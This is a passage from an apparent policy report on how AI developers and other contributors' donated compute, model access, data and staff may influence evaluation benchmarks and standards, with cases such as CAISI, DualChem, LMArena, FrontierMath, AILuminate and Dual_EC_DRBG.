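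Suppose 100 flaws look identical to EPSS, but attackers exploit ten of them every month and never touch the other 90. EPSS gives each flaw a score of 0.10, which is correct on average. After 20 periods, the formula gives every flaw a LEV of 88%, which implies that attackers have exploited 88 of the 100, when they have exploited only ten. Real cases are less extreme, and the model has some information that separates flaws, but the example shows that LEV can overestimate past attacks and may not be a lower bound. Mell and Spring list mistaken assumptions about independence as a possible source of error.

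Their totals give some reason for concern. When they applied the formula to all 273,979 flaws in January 2025, it implied that attackers had exploited 39,925 of them, or 14.6%. Empirical Security said in 2026 that its own sensors and data sources had recorded more than 18,000 exploited flaws, less than half as many, but that it doesn't see every attack. For the newest flaws, which had scores only from the more accurate third version of EPSS, the formula implied a share of only 1.5%. Mell and Spring say this is partly because attackers have had less time to exploit newer flaws, and they warn that the older data contain more errors.

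LEV also misses many flaws that attackers have exploited. Even when Mell and Spring counted every flaw with a LEV above 0.1, they found no more than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list. They conclude that LEV can help estimate how complete such a list is, but can't replace it.

Nobody knows LEV's margin of error, because testing it requires records of attacks that the public doesn't have. NIST has asked companies for datasets that show when attackers first exploited each flaw and that include many flaws they never exploited. The agency would then depend on donated data both to calculate the metric and to check it. If the records came from the companies that already supply EPSS, and their sensors didn't detect attacks on a flaw, that flaw would look safe in both the metric and the test. Hospitals, manufacturers and other organisations outside the donors' usual customers could provide a more independent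 check, if they have sensors that can detect the attacks.

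## Donated compute, model access and staff in AI evaluation

NIST's metric for past attacks depends on records that only security companies hold. Tests of AI models depend on companies even more, because the developer owns the model and often has the best equipment, data and staff for testing it.

### What a test uses up

Compute is the easiest input to price. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000, or $1.84 an attempt, on 21,730 attempts by AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. At this price, one attempt at each of the 507 office tasks described earlier would cost about $930 per model, and the 20 attempts per task needed to measure reliability would cost about $18,700. A developer runs its own model at cost, while a university normally pays the list price.

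Model access is harder to replace. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only the developer can provide access before release. If a model runs on the developer's own machines, only the developer can switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If a model could correctly answer 60% of the questions on a chemical-weapons test but refused half of all questions at random, it would score 30%. A tester who couldn't switch off the refusals couldn't tell how many questions the model was able to answer.

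A good test also needs questions that weren't in the models' training data, and specialists to write and grade them. If 600 chemistry questions each took a specialist five hours at $100 an hour, they would cost $300,000. Developers already pay for this kind of work on their own products, and their reports on new models are often the only public account of how they did it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each report included useful details that the others left out.

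Some of the methods also come from the developers. In a comment to NIST, Wichita State University and others sorted AI evaluation into several schools of thought and described the one that tests for extreme or harmful capabilities as the newest, the closest to AI developers and the furthest from traditional testing. A government that wants to measure such capabilities therefore starts with methods that developers helped to invent.

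### What developers lend to CAISI

NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which began in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, by late October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated the first two to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

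The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and carry out related research. These tests are separate from the work of the NIST AI Consortium, which has its own contract and task groups. The developers mainly contribute access to their models, and CAISI could not buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere.

CAISI can test some models without the developer's help. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could run them on its own machines and publish the results without asking the company. A developer that lends an unreleased model can attach conditions, and the government does not appear to have published the full agreements. CAISI may therefore have more freedom to choose its methods and report its findings when it tests a foreign competitor's open model than when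 it tests an American company's closed one.

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the metrics resemble those that the developers already used.

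### A chemistry test from Scale AI

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI, is the clearest example of a company giving CAISI a measurement method. Scale, which sells data and testing services, signed a research agreement with CAISI in February 2025, and the two released the test on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts chose the test's 600 questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale ran the test on about 30 leading models.

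Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale's influence would therefore lie in details such as which questions count and how to grade them. Scale focused on realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks had used openly harmful requests. A company whose safeguards mainly catch openly harmful requests would probably score worse on the new test than on the old ones.

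Scale said it wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a language model, which evaluators call "uplift", but the headline figures give the models' accuracy, about 50% in general and 67% for the best. A model could answer 67% of the questions correctly and provide little uplift if novices could find the same answers with a search engine. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who used the model with people who didn't.

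Scale would benefit if agencies came to rely on this type of test. Fenkell called the project a possible "blueprint" and said the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about. Scale also has a commercial tie to a model developer, Meta, which bought a 49% non-voting stake in the company in June 2025. None of this shows that Scale designed the questions to favour anyone, but outsiders can't check, because Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

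Another CAISI agreement might reduce this conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for joint calculations on confidential data, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). With such software, a developer could keep its model private and a testing company its questions, while both allowed an agreed calculation and saw only the approved result. An auditor could also calculate whether one developer's models did unusually well on certain questions without publishing the questions. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, so OpenMined's software could shape future methods, but anyone can copy or replace the code.

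### Whose methods entered the guidance

CAISI published its first guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026. It covers how evaluators set objectives, choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices reflect CAISI's experience "partnering with leading U.S. AI organizations" as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. The announcement does not identify which practice came from which partner.

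The draft takes its approach to uncertainty from one of NIST's own technical notes and its definition of robustness from an ISO and IEC vocabulary. AI developers did not write either document for this purpose.

The comment period on the draft of AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, and CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, including those from developers. People may be able to obtain the emailed comments under the Freedom of Information Act. Practice varies within NIST, which says it may release comments on a later evaluation framework, AI 200-2 (NIST 2026). Without the comments on AI 800-2, researchers can make the comparison of drafts and final texts described earlier only for commenters who publish their own letters.

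Two groups from outside the industry commented on NIST's draft guidance. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights organisations praised the effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible and asked CAISI to strengthen and expand it. Princeton University academics made more technical requests in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Their study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. It found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

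The Princeton researchers wanted CAISI to make repeated attempts a basic requirement. The draft had mainly treated the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The first section's example of one attempt versus ten shows why this matters for rankings. If the final version requires repeated attempts, that will be some evidence that the comment had an effect, though others may have privately asked for the same change.

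Proving high reliability takes a lot of compute. In a filing on the security of AI agents, Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026). To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At $1.84 each, that costs about $5,500. For 99.999%, the tester needs about 300,000 attempts, which cost $552,000. If nobody paid for that, the committee would probably have to accept a weaker test, even if it agreed with Princeton.

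#### What the developers asked for

One earlier NIST project allows a partial comparison between developers' requests and the later text. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by AI companies. Its members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The companies can therefore agree on a position before they approach NIST, much as mobile-phone companies used outside consortia to prepare proposals for 3GPP.

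The Frontier Model Forum (2024) commented on the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a guide to preventing people from using powerful models to cause harm. It asked NIST to clarify the use of "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. It also asked for more detail on the role of subject experts, a more nuanced approach to publishing evaluations, and a clearer distinction between a model and the system built around it.

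NIST said that the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, released in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk. The overlap with the forum's request is weak evidence that the forum influenced the draft, because academics who studied openly available models had argued for the same approach in early 2024, and it is a reasonable way to define the risk. The approach also suits developers, since a model looks safer when the comparison includes everything a search engine can find.

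The forum later commented on NIST's outline for a testing standard under the Zero Drafts project, and said its input drew on its members' technical expertise and the consensus they had developed through the forum (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). NIST says that submissions to this project become public, so comparing them with the forthcoming draft should be a better test of whether developers' requests change the text.

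Companies also contribute by publishing benchmarks that other people use. NIST demonstrated its own statistical method by analysing results from 22 models on three public benchmarks. The method estimates a model's ability and a question's difficulty separately, which often gives a more precise margin of error. Researchers at Google and Stanford created one of the benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, and a team led from the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, created another, Global-MMLU. NIST chose the method but relied partly on companies for the questions. Neither company had to join a consortium or sign an agreement to supply them.

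#### The international network's advice

CAISI also founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In December 2025 it hosted the members in San Diego, with representatives of industry and technical organisations, to identify good practices for automated tests. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the resulting consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests. NIST did not name the companies that attended.

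In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned this work into *Best Practice*, its advice for independent evaluators. *Best Practice* built heavily on the January draft of AI 800-2, so any influence that American companies had on that draft could have spread to other countries before CAISI finished AI 800-2.

The bibliography suggests that developers did not dominate the advice. Its 27 entries do not list the authors' employers, but many of the authors are well known.

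| Origin of the reference | Number |
|---|---|
| Agencies in the network, mainly in the UK and US | 12 |
| Papers with a co-author at Microsoft, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | 4 |
| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | 2 |
| RAND, a research institute | 1 |
| Others, mostly universities | 8 |

The count of company papers is a minimum, since some academics also work part-time for companies. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote all four papers, which argue that evaluators should define the concept they want to measure and then check that the test captures it. The network gives similar advice, but social scientists have long worked this way, and Microsoft has no obvious way to profit from it more than its rivals do. The references also include METR, RAND and university researchers, so they look more like a cross-section of the field than one industry's position.

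The network's advice leaves a lot of room for disagreement over scores. The network warns evaluators that counting a task as solved after any successful attempt measures something different from the average success rate, and asks them to choose the rule that fits their purpose. No developer has secured a favourable scoring rule, but a developer that runs its own test can still choose one.

The network's advice on checking results gives developers a less visible advantage. Companies that host a model can change it in ways that lower its performance, so the network recommends that evaluators compare early results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it also makes the developer's procedure a reference point. Suppose a developer reports 80% after choosing the prompts that worked best,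 and an independent evaluator gets 65% with ordinary prompts. The evaluator will look for a mistake and may adopt the developer's prompts, although 65% may be closer to what customers get. If the evaluator had scored 79%, it would not have noticed the same flaw in the prompts.

The network's shared advice left out tests of safeguards, AI agents and human uplift, though the network acknowledged that automated scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can grade easily. Independent evaluators can run automated question tests with little help. Tests of safeguards often need a developer's cooperation, and uplift studies need many human participants, so outside help matters most in the areas the advice doesn't cover.

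#### Measuring uplift

NIST has started on one of those areas, uplift. It released a first draft of its guidance, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Nobody can compare what developers asked for with what NIST changed until the comment period ends and NIST revises the text.

Organisations outside the large developers have done some of the groundwork. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), a team led from RAND with members from six universities, examined how to solve the problems of uplift studies, which usually assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare the results.

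METR (2026) had trouble recruiting developers for an experiment with this design. It had found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower in early 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. If half of the developers worked 40% faster with AI and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 20%, but an experiment that only the second half joined would find no gain.

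Study participants are also an in-kind contribution, and large employers may have better access to them than a non-profit does, because a company can ask its staff to do some tasks without AI as part of their job. If NIST's final guidance requires data from such studies, AI developers and their big customers could supply much of it, and they would choose which employees and tasks to include.

### Free access without payment

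METR, an independent evaluator, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the direct financial incentive to please a client. It has accepted free model access and compute credits, however, and it still depends on developers for access. A developer that disliked a report could withhold its next model.

The terms of access differ from one test to the next. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, which limited how many tasks it could run and how carefully it could examine the results. Later that year it had four weeks with GPT-5 and saw the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from the public. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition in the report and said that none of its other reports had been subject to it.

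OpenAI's review of METR's report could affect the published account without changing the test. If a result had depended on confidential details, OpenAI could have asked METR to remove them, and readers would have had to take the conclusion on trust. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI used its approval to hide an unwelcome result.

The length of access can affect the choice of method more directly. If an evaluator wants to give a model 200 tasks that each need two days of expert checking, the checking takes 400 days of work, or more than five weeks for 15 people. With three weeks of access, the evaluator would have to use fewer tasks, check them less carefully or replace the experts with automated scoring. A developer could therefore push an evaluator towards tests that take less work by providing its model late, even if the delay came from an ordinary release schedule.

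METR's work has influenced public guidance despite these constraints. The international network lists two of METR's guides and refers evaluators of AI agents to METR's protocol. This suggests that contributors don't have to be wealthy to get their methods adopted, although METR needed access to the companies' models to gain much of its experience.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings and ranks the models. Developers supply the models and get feedback from a large audience.

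In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this arrangement favoured a few companies. The site let some developers test unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, respectively, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

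A developer can raise its rating by choosing the best of many private scores, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and voting noise gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues observed such noise when they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart, with four other models in between.

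The data could also help developers. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of conversation data from the site, and its win rate on a test that resembles the site's prompts rose from 23.5% with none of the data to 49.9% with the largest amount. A company that receives more of the data can therefore adapt its model to the people who vote there, which may not make it better for other users.

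LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures and its conclusion that the site was unfair. It replied that any developer could ask for private tests, that it had published its policy on unreleased models a year earlier, and that companies did not get better treatment by submitting more models. LMArena may well have treated developers equally, but a company with 27 versions to test benefits more from private testing than a university with one. The same difficulty in separating volume from favouritism makes proposals at 3GPP hard to interpret.

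If LMArena gathers fresh votes after a model's release, those votes should remove the part of the score that came from luck, but not the benefit of choosing the version that voters really prefer. Meta's launch showed how large that benefit could be. Meta advertised the second-place rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation, while the version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it. LMArena said that Meta had not followed the site's policy as intended, and changed the policy.

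Several of the critics had a conflict of interest because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their evidence on identical models and unequal data still deserves weight, because LMArena has the records to correct it if it is wrong.

The dispute over LMArena concerns a leaderboard, not a formal standard, and no company appears to have written the voting rules. But the rules for private testing and for how often each model appears were part of the measurement procedure, and they affected which model ranked first. This is perhaps the strongest numerical evidence in AI evaluation that a contributor's resources can change a score. It doesn't show that the companies' contributions led LMArena to choose those rules.

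### When the contribution was money

FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics from the research group Epoch AI, is a contrasting case because OpenAI paid for it. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until the day in December 2024 when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying or had access.

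Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. It also prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute, a stronger set-up or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also tested an earlier version of the model. These differences could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

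OpenAI's funding gave it early access to Epoch's test and the chance to choose the conditions of the first published score. An in-kind contributor could obtain both. Cash made the relationship easier to recognise as a conflict of interest. If OpenAI had instead lent ten mathematicians to write the problems, its staff could have known the questions just as well, and Epoch might have thanked them in the acknowledgements without calling the help funding.

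### Who staffs the committees

MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members, depends on donated labour. Engineers from member companies, academics and other volunteers write its benchmarks in working groups. Its president, Peter Mattson, is an engineer at Google. The consortium's best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Intel submit their own results, and rival submitters, who have a reason to look for tricks, review them before publication.

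MLCommons released its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. It uses about 24,000 prompts that try to get a chatbot to help with harmful acts in 12 categories. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the rest secret to protect the test against companies that train on the published half.

The grades compare each system with a reference built from smaller, openly available models.

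| Grade | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate |

The choice of reference can therefore change a grade. A system that gives harmful responses 1.5% of the time is "good" if the reference does so 2% of the time, but "very good" if the working group chooses a worse reference with a rate of 4%. Companies in the group would share an interest in the worse reference, and competition between them would not protect the public, just as competition between cigarette makers did not correct the ISO smoking machine test.

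In the first results, models from Anthropic and Microsoft scored "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model scored "good". The only "poor" grade went to OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which Mattson said was a research model not designed with safety in mind. OLMo's last place is consistent with a biased test, but also with a fair test of a model without much safety training.

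Companies also supply many of the people who write Europe's AI standards. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, authorities will presume that companies that follow it meet the matching legal requirements. This gives firms a stronger reason to influence JTC 21 than to influence voluntary NIST guidance.

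Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of 143 members of the committee came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Some of the consultants may represent the technology companies that hire them, while others may advise public bodies or small firms. The group's case is strongest if most of them work for large developers, but the 55% figure does not show whether they do.

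The figures count only who is present, and members' formal power is also smaller than their share of the seats suggests. National standards bodies appoint the experts and vote on the finished drafts, so a technology company cannot outvote a country by sending more engineers. But the experts write the text that the national bodies vote on, and organisations that can spare staff for years of meetings will have more chances to write it.

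### Data that NIST keeps to itself

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a public alternative to tests that companies run. It runs volunteers' models on data that the models' developers have never seen. NIST provides the scoring and treats the data and models as controlled information (NIST (2026)). As a result, a company can't train on the questions, choose its own scoring rule or run the test under conditions that suit its model.

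The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny structures used in quantum computing research), genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. It warns that a model's scores on the current tasks may not predict its performance elsewhere.

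NIST still depends on contributions from outside organisations, which can offer a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. In return, they learn how leading models handle their problem. NIST plans to choose among the early offers by how easy they are to include and how much impact they would have. This could favour organisations that already have clean data and staff to prepare it. A hospital with poorly organised records might have a more important task but take NIST much longer to accommodate.

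The data supplier also chooses what the test rewards. A laboratory that wants to identify quantum dots has little reason to prefer one company's model, but an AI developer could supply a task that its own model already does well. If NIST let one company supply both a dataset and a model, the company with the most to gain would be the only competitor that had seen the data. NIST could avoid this by leaving the supplier's models out of the ranking for that test.

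NIST says it will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and publish scores under each model's name with a measure of uncertainty. To avoid the selection problem at LMArena, it would also have to count and report every version a company submitted. Hidden test data would keep a company from training on the answers, but a company that could try 27 versions and publish one could still pick the luckiest score.

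## Rules meant to limit contributors' influence

Keeping test data hidden can stop a company from training on the answers, but it doesn't limit the company's influence over what the test measures. Standards bodies, courts and governments have tried to limit that influence with rules about who sits on committees, who pays and what outsiders can see. Few researchers have measured whether these rules work, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases.

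### Balance and liability

Since 1996, US law has required federal agencies to use standards from private bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. The President's Office of Management and Budget sets out which bodies qualify in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. A qualifying body must be open to interested parties, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. It must also be balanced, with a broad range of participants and no single interest dominating the decisions.

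The Circular sets no numerical limits for balance, but the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, does. Its usual test is that no interest category, such as producers or users, should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on other committees. A safety committee with ten members from AI developers, ten from companies that buy AI, and ten from universities and public agencies would pass this test even if the developers' engineers wrote every draft.

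These criteria apply to standards bodies, not to groups like the NIST AI Consortium, where NIST relies on having the final say.

A 1970s case shows what a volunteer can do for an employer. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code, which most US states had by then made law. One of the code's rules covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, with a cutoff that included a time delay.

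A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rule. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

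In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for the conduct of its volunteers, although they had acted to benefit a company and not ASME. The majority reasoned that a standards body is best placed to police its volunteers and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to do so.

A lawsuit is a threat only if a victim discovers the abuse and can afford to sue. Hydrolevel could put a price on its lost sales, but a member of the public who relies on a weak AI test would find it much harder to prove a loss. In 2004 Congress also reduced the damages that standards bodies can face if they notify the government of their work. Only bodies whose procedures are consistent with Circular A-119 qualify, so the law encourages balanced procedures but also weakens the penalty for abuse.

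### Limits on votes and seats

If a standards body gives a vote to every member who attends a meeting, a company can win by paying for more people to join and attend. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had kept within the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that this did not protect them from antitrust law.

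Giving each organisation one vote prevents it from gaining votes by sending more people. In 2006 the engineering association IEEE suspended its 802.20 group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband, after complaints that some participants were dominating it. IEEE switched the group to one vote per organisation in 2007. The group finished its standard in 2008, but few companies used it, so the case doesn't show whether the new voting rule led to better technical choices.

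3GPP also gives each member one vote, and subsidiaries count as separate members. Its rules require chairs to be impartial. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, members who doubt a chair's neutrality can take their objection to the parent committee, and a working group can dismiss its chair by secret vote. At the IETF, participants have challenged chairs' impartiality several times, but the appeals bodies found no conflict of interest related to the chairs' employers. That may be because the chairs behaved well or because the conflicts were too hard to prove.

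The IETF limits employers' influence only in the selection of its senior leaders. Ten randomly chosen volunteers select them, and no more than two of the ten may share an employer. If 30% of the volunteers worked for one company, that company would get three or more seats about 62% of the time without the limit. The rule therefore prevents a real imbalance, but the committee does not choose measurement methods.

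The closest thing to a test of balance rules is Baron and Kanevskaia's comparison of the IETF and 3GPP, described earlier. Working for a leading employer clearly helped people become chairs only at the IETF. The IETF has traditionally rejected balancing interests, whereas 3GPP requires it, so balance may explain the difference. But with only two organisations, any other difference between them could also explain it.

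The EU has taken some votes away from companies. Companies vote directly in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, and larger ones can have more votes. But since July 2023, only national standards bodies have been able to make the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests from ETSI. Company engineers can still write the drafts.

### Paying for people who cannot pay

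EU Regulation 1025/2012 deals with the cost of taking part. It requires the European standards organisations to help small businesses, consumer groups, and environmental and social groups participate, and it lets the EU fund organisations that represent them, including ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards. The representative organisations can send experts to committees and comment on drafts, but they do not vote on the result.

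EU money helps these groups take part in committees, but it doesn't pay for as much work as a large company can do. If one funded expert covers 20 committees and works 220 days a year, each committee gets 11 days. A company engineer who spends a tenth of the year on one committee gives it 22 days, and the company can send several engineers. Despite the EU's support, civil society had only 9% of the members that Corporate Europe Observatory counted in the European committee on AI standards. Nobody appears to have compared committees with and without funded experts to see whether the experts changed the choice of method.

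Public compute could help researchers develop methods that no company wants to pay for. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers access to computers, data and models. A grant of about $18,700 in computing time would be enough to run the office-task reliability test described earlier on one model.

The American pilot, however, depends heavily on company contributions. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered credits for its models. Researchers who get access through a public programme depend less on any single company's approval, because public officials allocate the time. But the donors still decide which machines and models are available. Governments avoid that problem when they buy the computers themselves, as the UK did with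 its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

### Open competition in cryptography

NIST chooses some cryptographic standards through open contests. It publishes the criteria first, accepts designs from anyone, publishes the designs and invites people to break them. For the Advanced Encryption Standard, NIST called for candidates in 1997 and accepted 15 the next year. Cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's design at the conference where the company presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgian researchers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over other finalists, including entries from IBM and RSA.

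A later contest, for encryption that can resist quantum computers, included a design called SIKE, whose team had members from Microsoft and Amazon. In 2022 two researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone could check that the attack worked, so the reputation and resources of SIKE's backers could not protect the design.

Most measurement methods are harder to test this way. An attack on a cipher either recovers the secret or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether an AI benchmark measures the right skill. NIST could still invite people to find ways to score highly without that skill. This would expose some faults, but it would not settle whether a task should count as solved after one success in ten attempts. 3GPP's blind listening tests and the W3C's call for independent implementations also make it harder for a company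 to pass off a poor design as a good one, but they don't settle such questions either.

#### A generator from the NSA

NIST did not hold a contest for Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption systems use as keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US, promoted the design and supplied its constants. NIST published it in 2006 as one of four recommended generators. The NSA is a government agency, but it gave expert staff time much as a company would, and US law required NIST to consult it.

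The generator uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve (a set of points that can be added together by fixed rules). It keeps a secret number s. At each step it calculates the point sQ, outputs most of that point's first coordinate, and uses the first coordinate of sP as the next value of s.

Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can predict the generator. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives

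d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which contains the next secret. The attacker can then calculate every later output. Without d, this shortcut is not practical.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possible back door in 2007. NIST kept recommending the generator until 2013, when press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST removed the generator from its guidance in 2014. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d. But the generator was much slower than the alternatives, so NIST would probably not have recommended it without the NSA's backing.

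Outside experts who reviewed the episode for NIST in 2014 advised it to hire more cryptographers and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice independently. NIST had the final say throughout, but that was not enough protection when the NSA knew more about the design than the NIST staff who approved it. The NIST AI Consortium could face the same problem with AI developers.

#### How an AI company's attack removed a candidate

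In 2026 a company changed a NIST contest by finding a weakness in HAWK, a candidate in the agency's search for more digital signatures that can resist quantum computers. Expert reviewers had studied HAWK for two years, and nobody had put it into use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

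Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. A key that should take 2^128 operations to break would then take only 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

Anthropic's staff and compute therefore removed HAWK from the competition. This was steering, as defined earlier, if NIST would otherwise have chosen HAWK, which was uncertain because other designs were still competing. But the attack improved the process, and nobody had to trust Anthropic because HAWK's designers could examine the attack themselves.

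A firm could still influence a contest unfairly by choosing which candidates to attack. Suppose a company enters one of five designs and spends $100,000 looking for weaknesses in each of the other four. Every attack it publishes may be correct, but its own design will have had less scrutiny. Rival companies could do the same, but a university team might not be able to afford it. NIST could reduce the imbalance by paying for similar attacks on every finalist.

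### Publishing who gave what

No standards body appears to publish a full account of what each company has contributed, including staff hours, compute and data, though several publish part of it.

| Body or project | What outsiders can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Each company's proposals and its staff's attendance | Work outside meetings |
| IETF | Drafts, emails and the employers that authors name | Clients and employers that authors leave out |
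| W3C | Participants' organisations and the editors of drafts | Hours worked |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | The products each company lent and where they were used | Who wrote which part of a guide |
| EPSS | Names of data donors | The data and each donor's effect on the scores |
| NIST AI Consortium | Statements from some members | What each member contributed |

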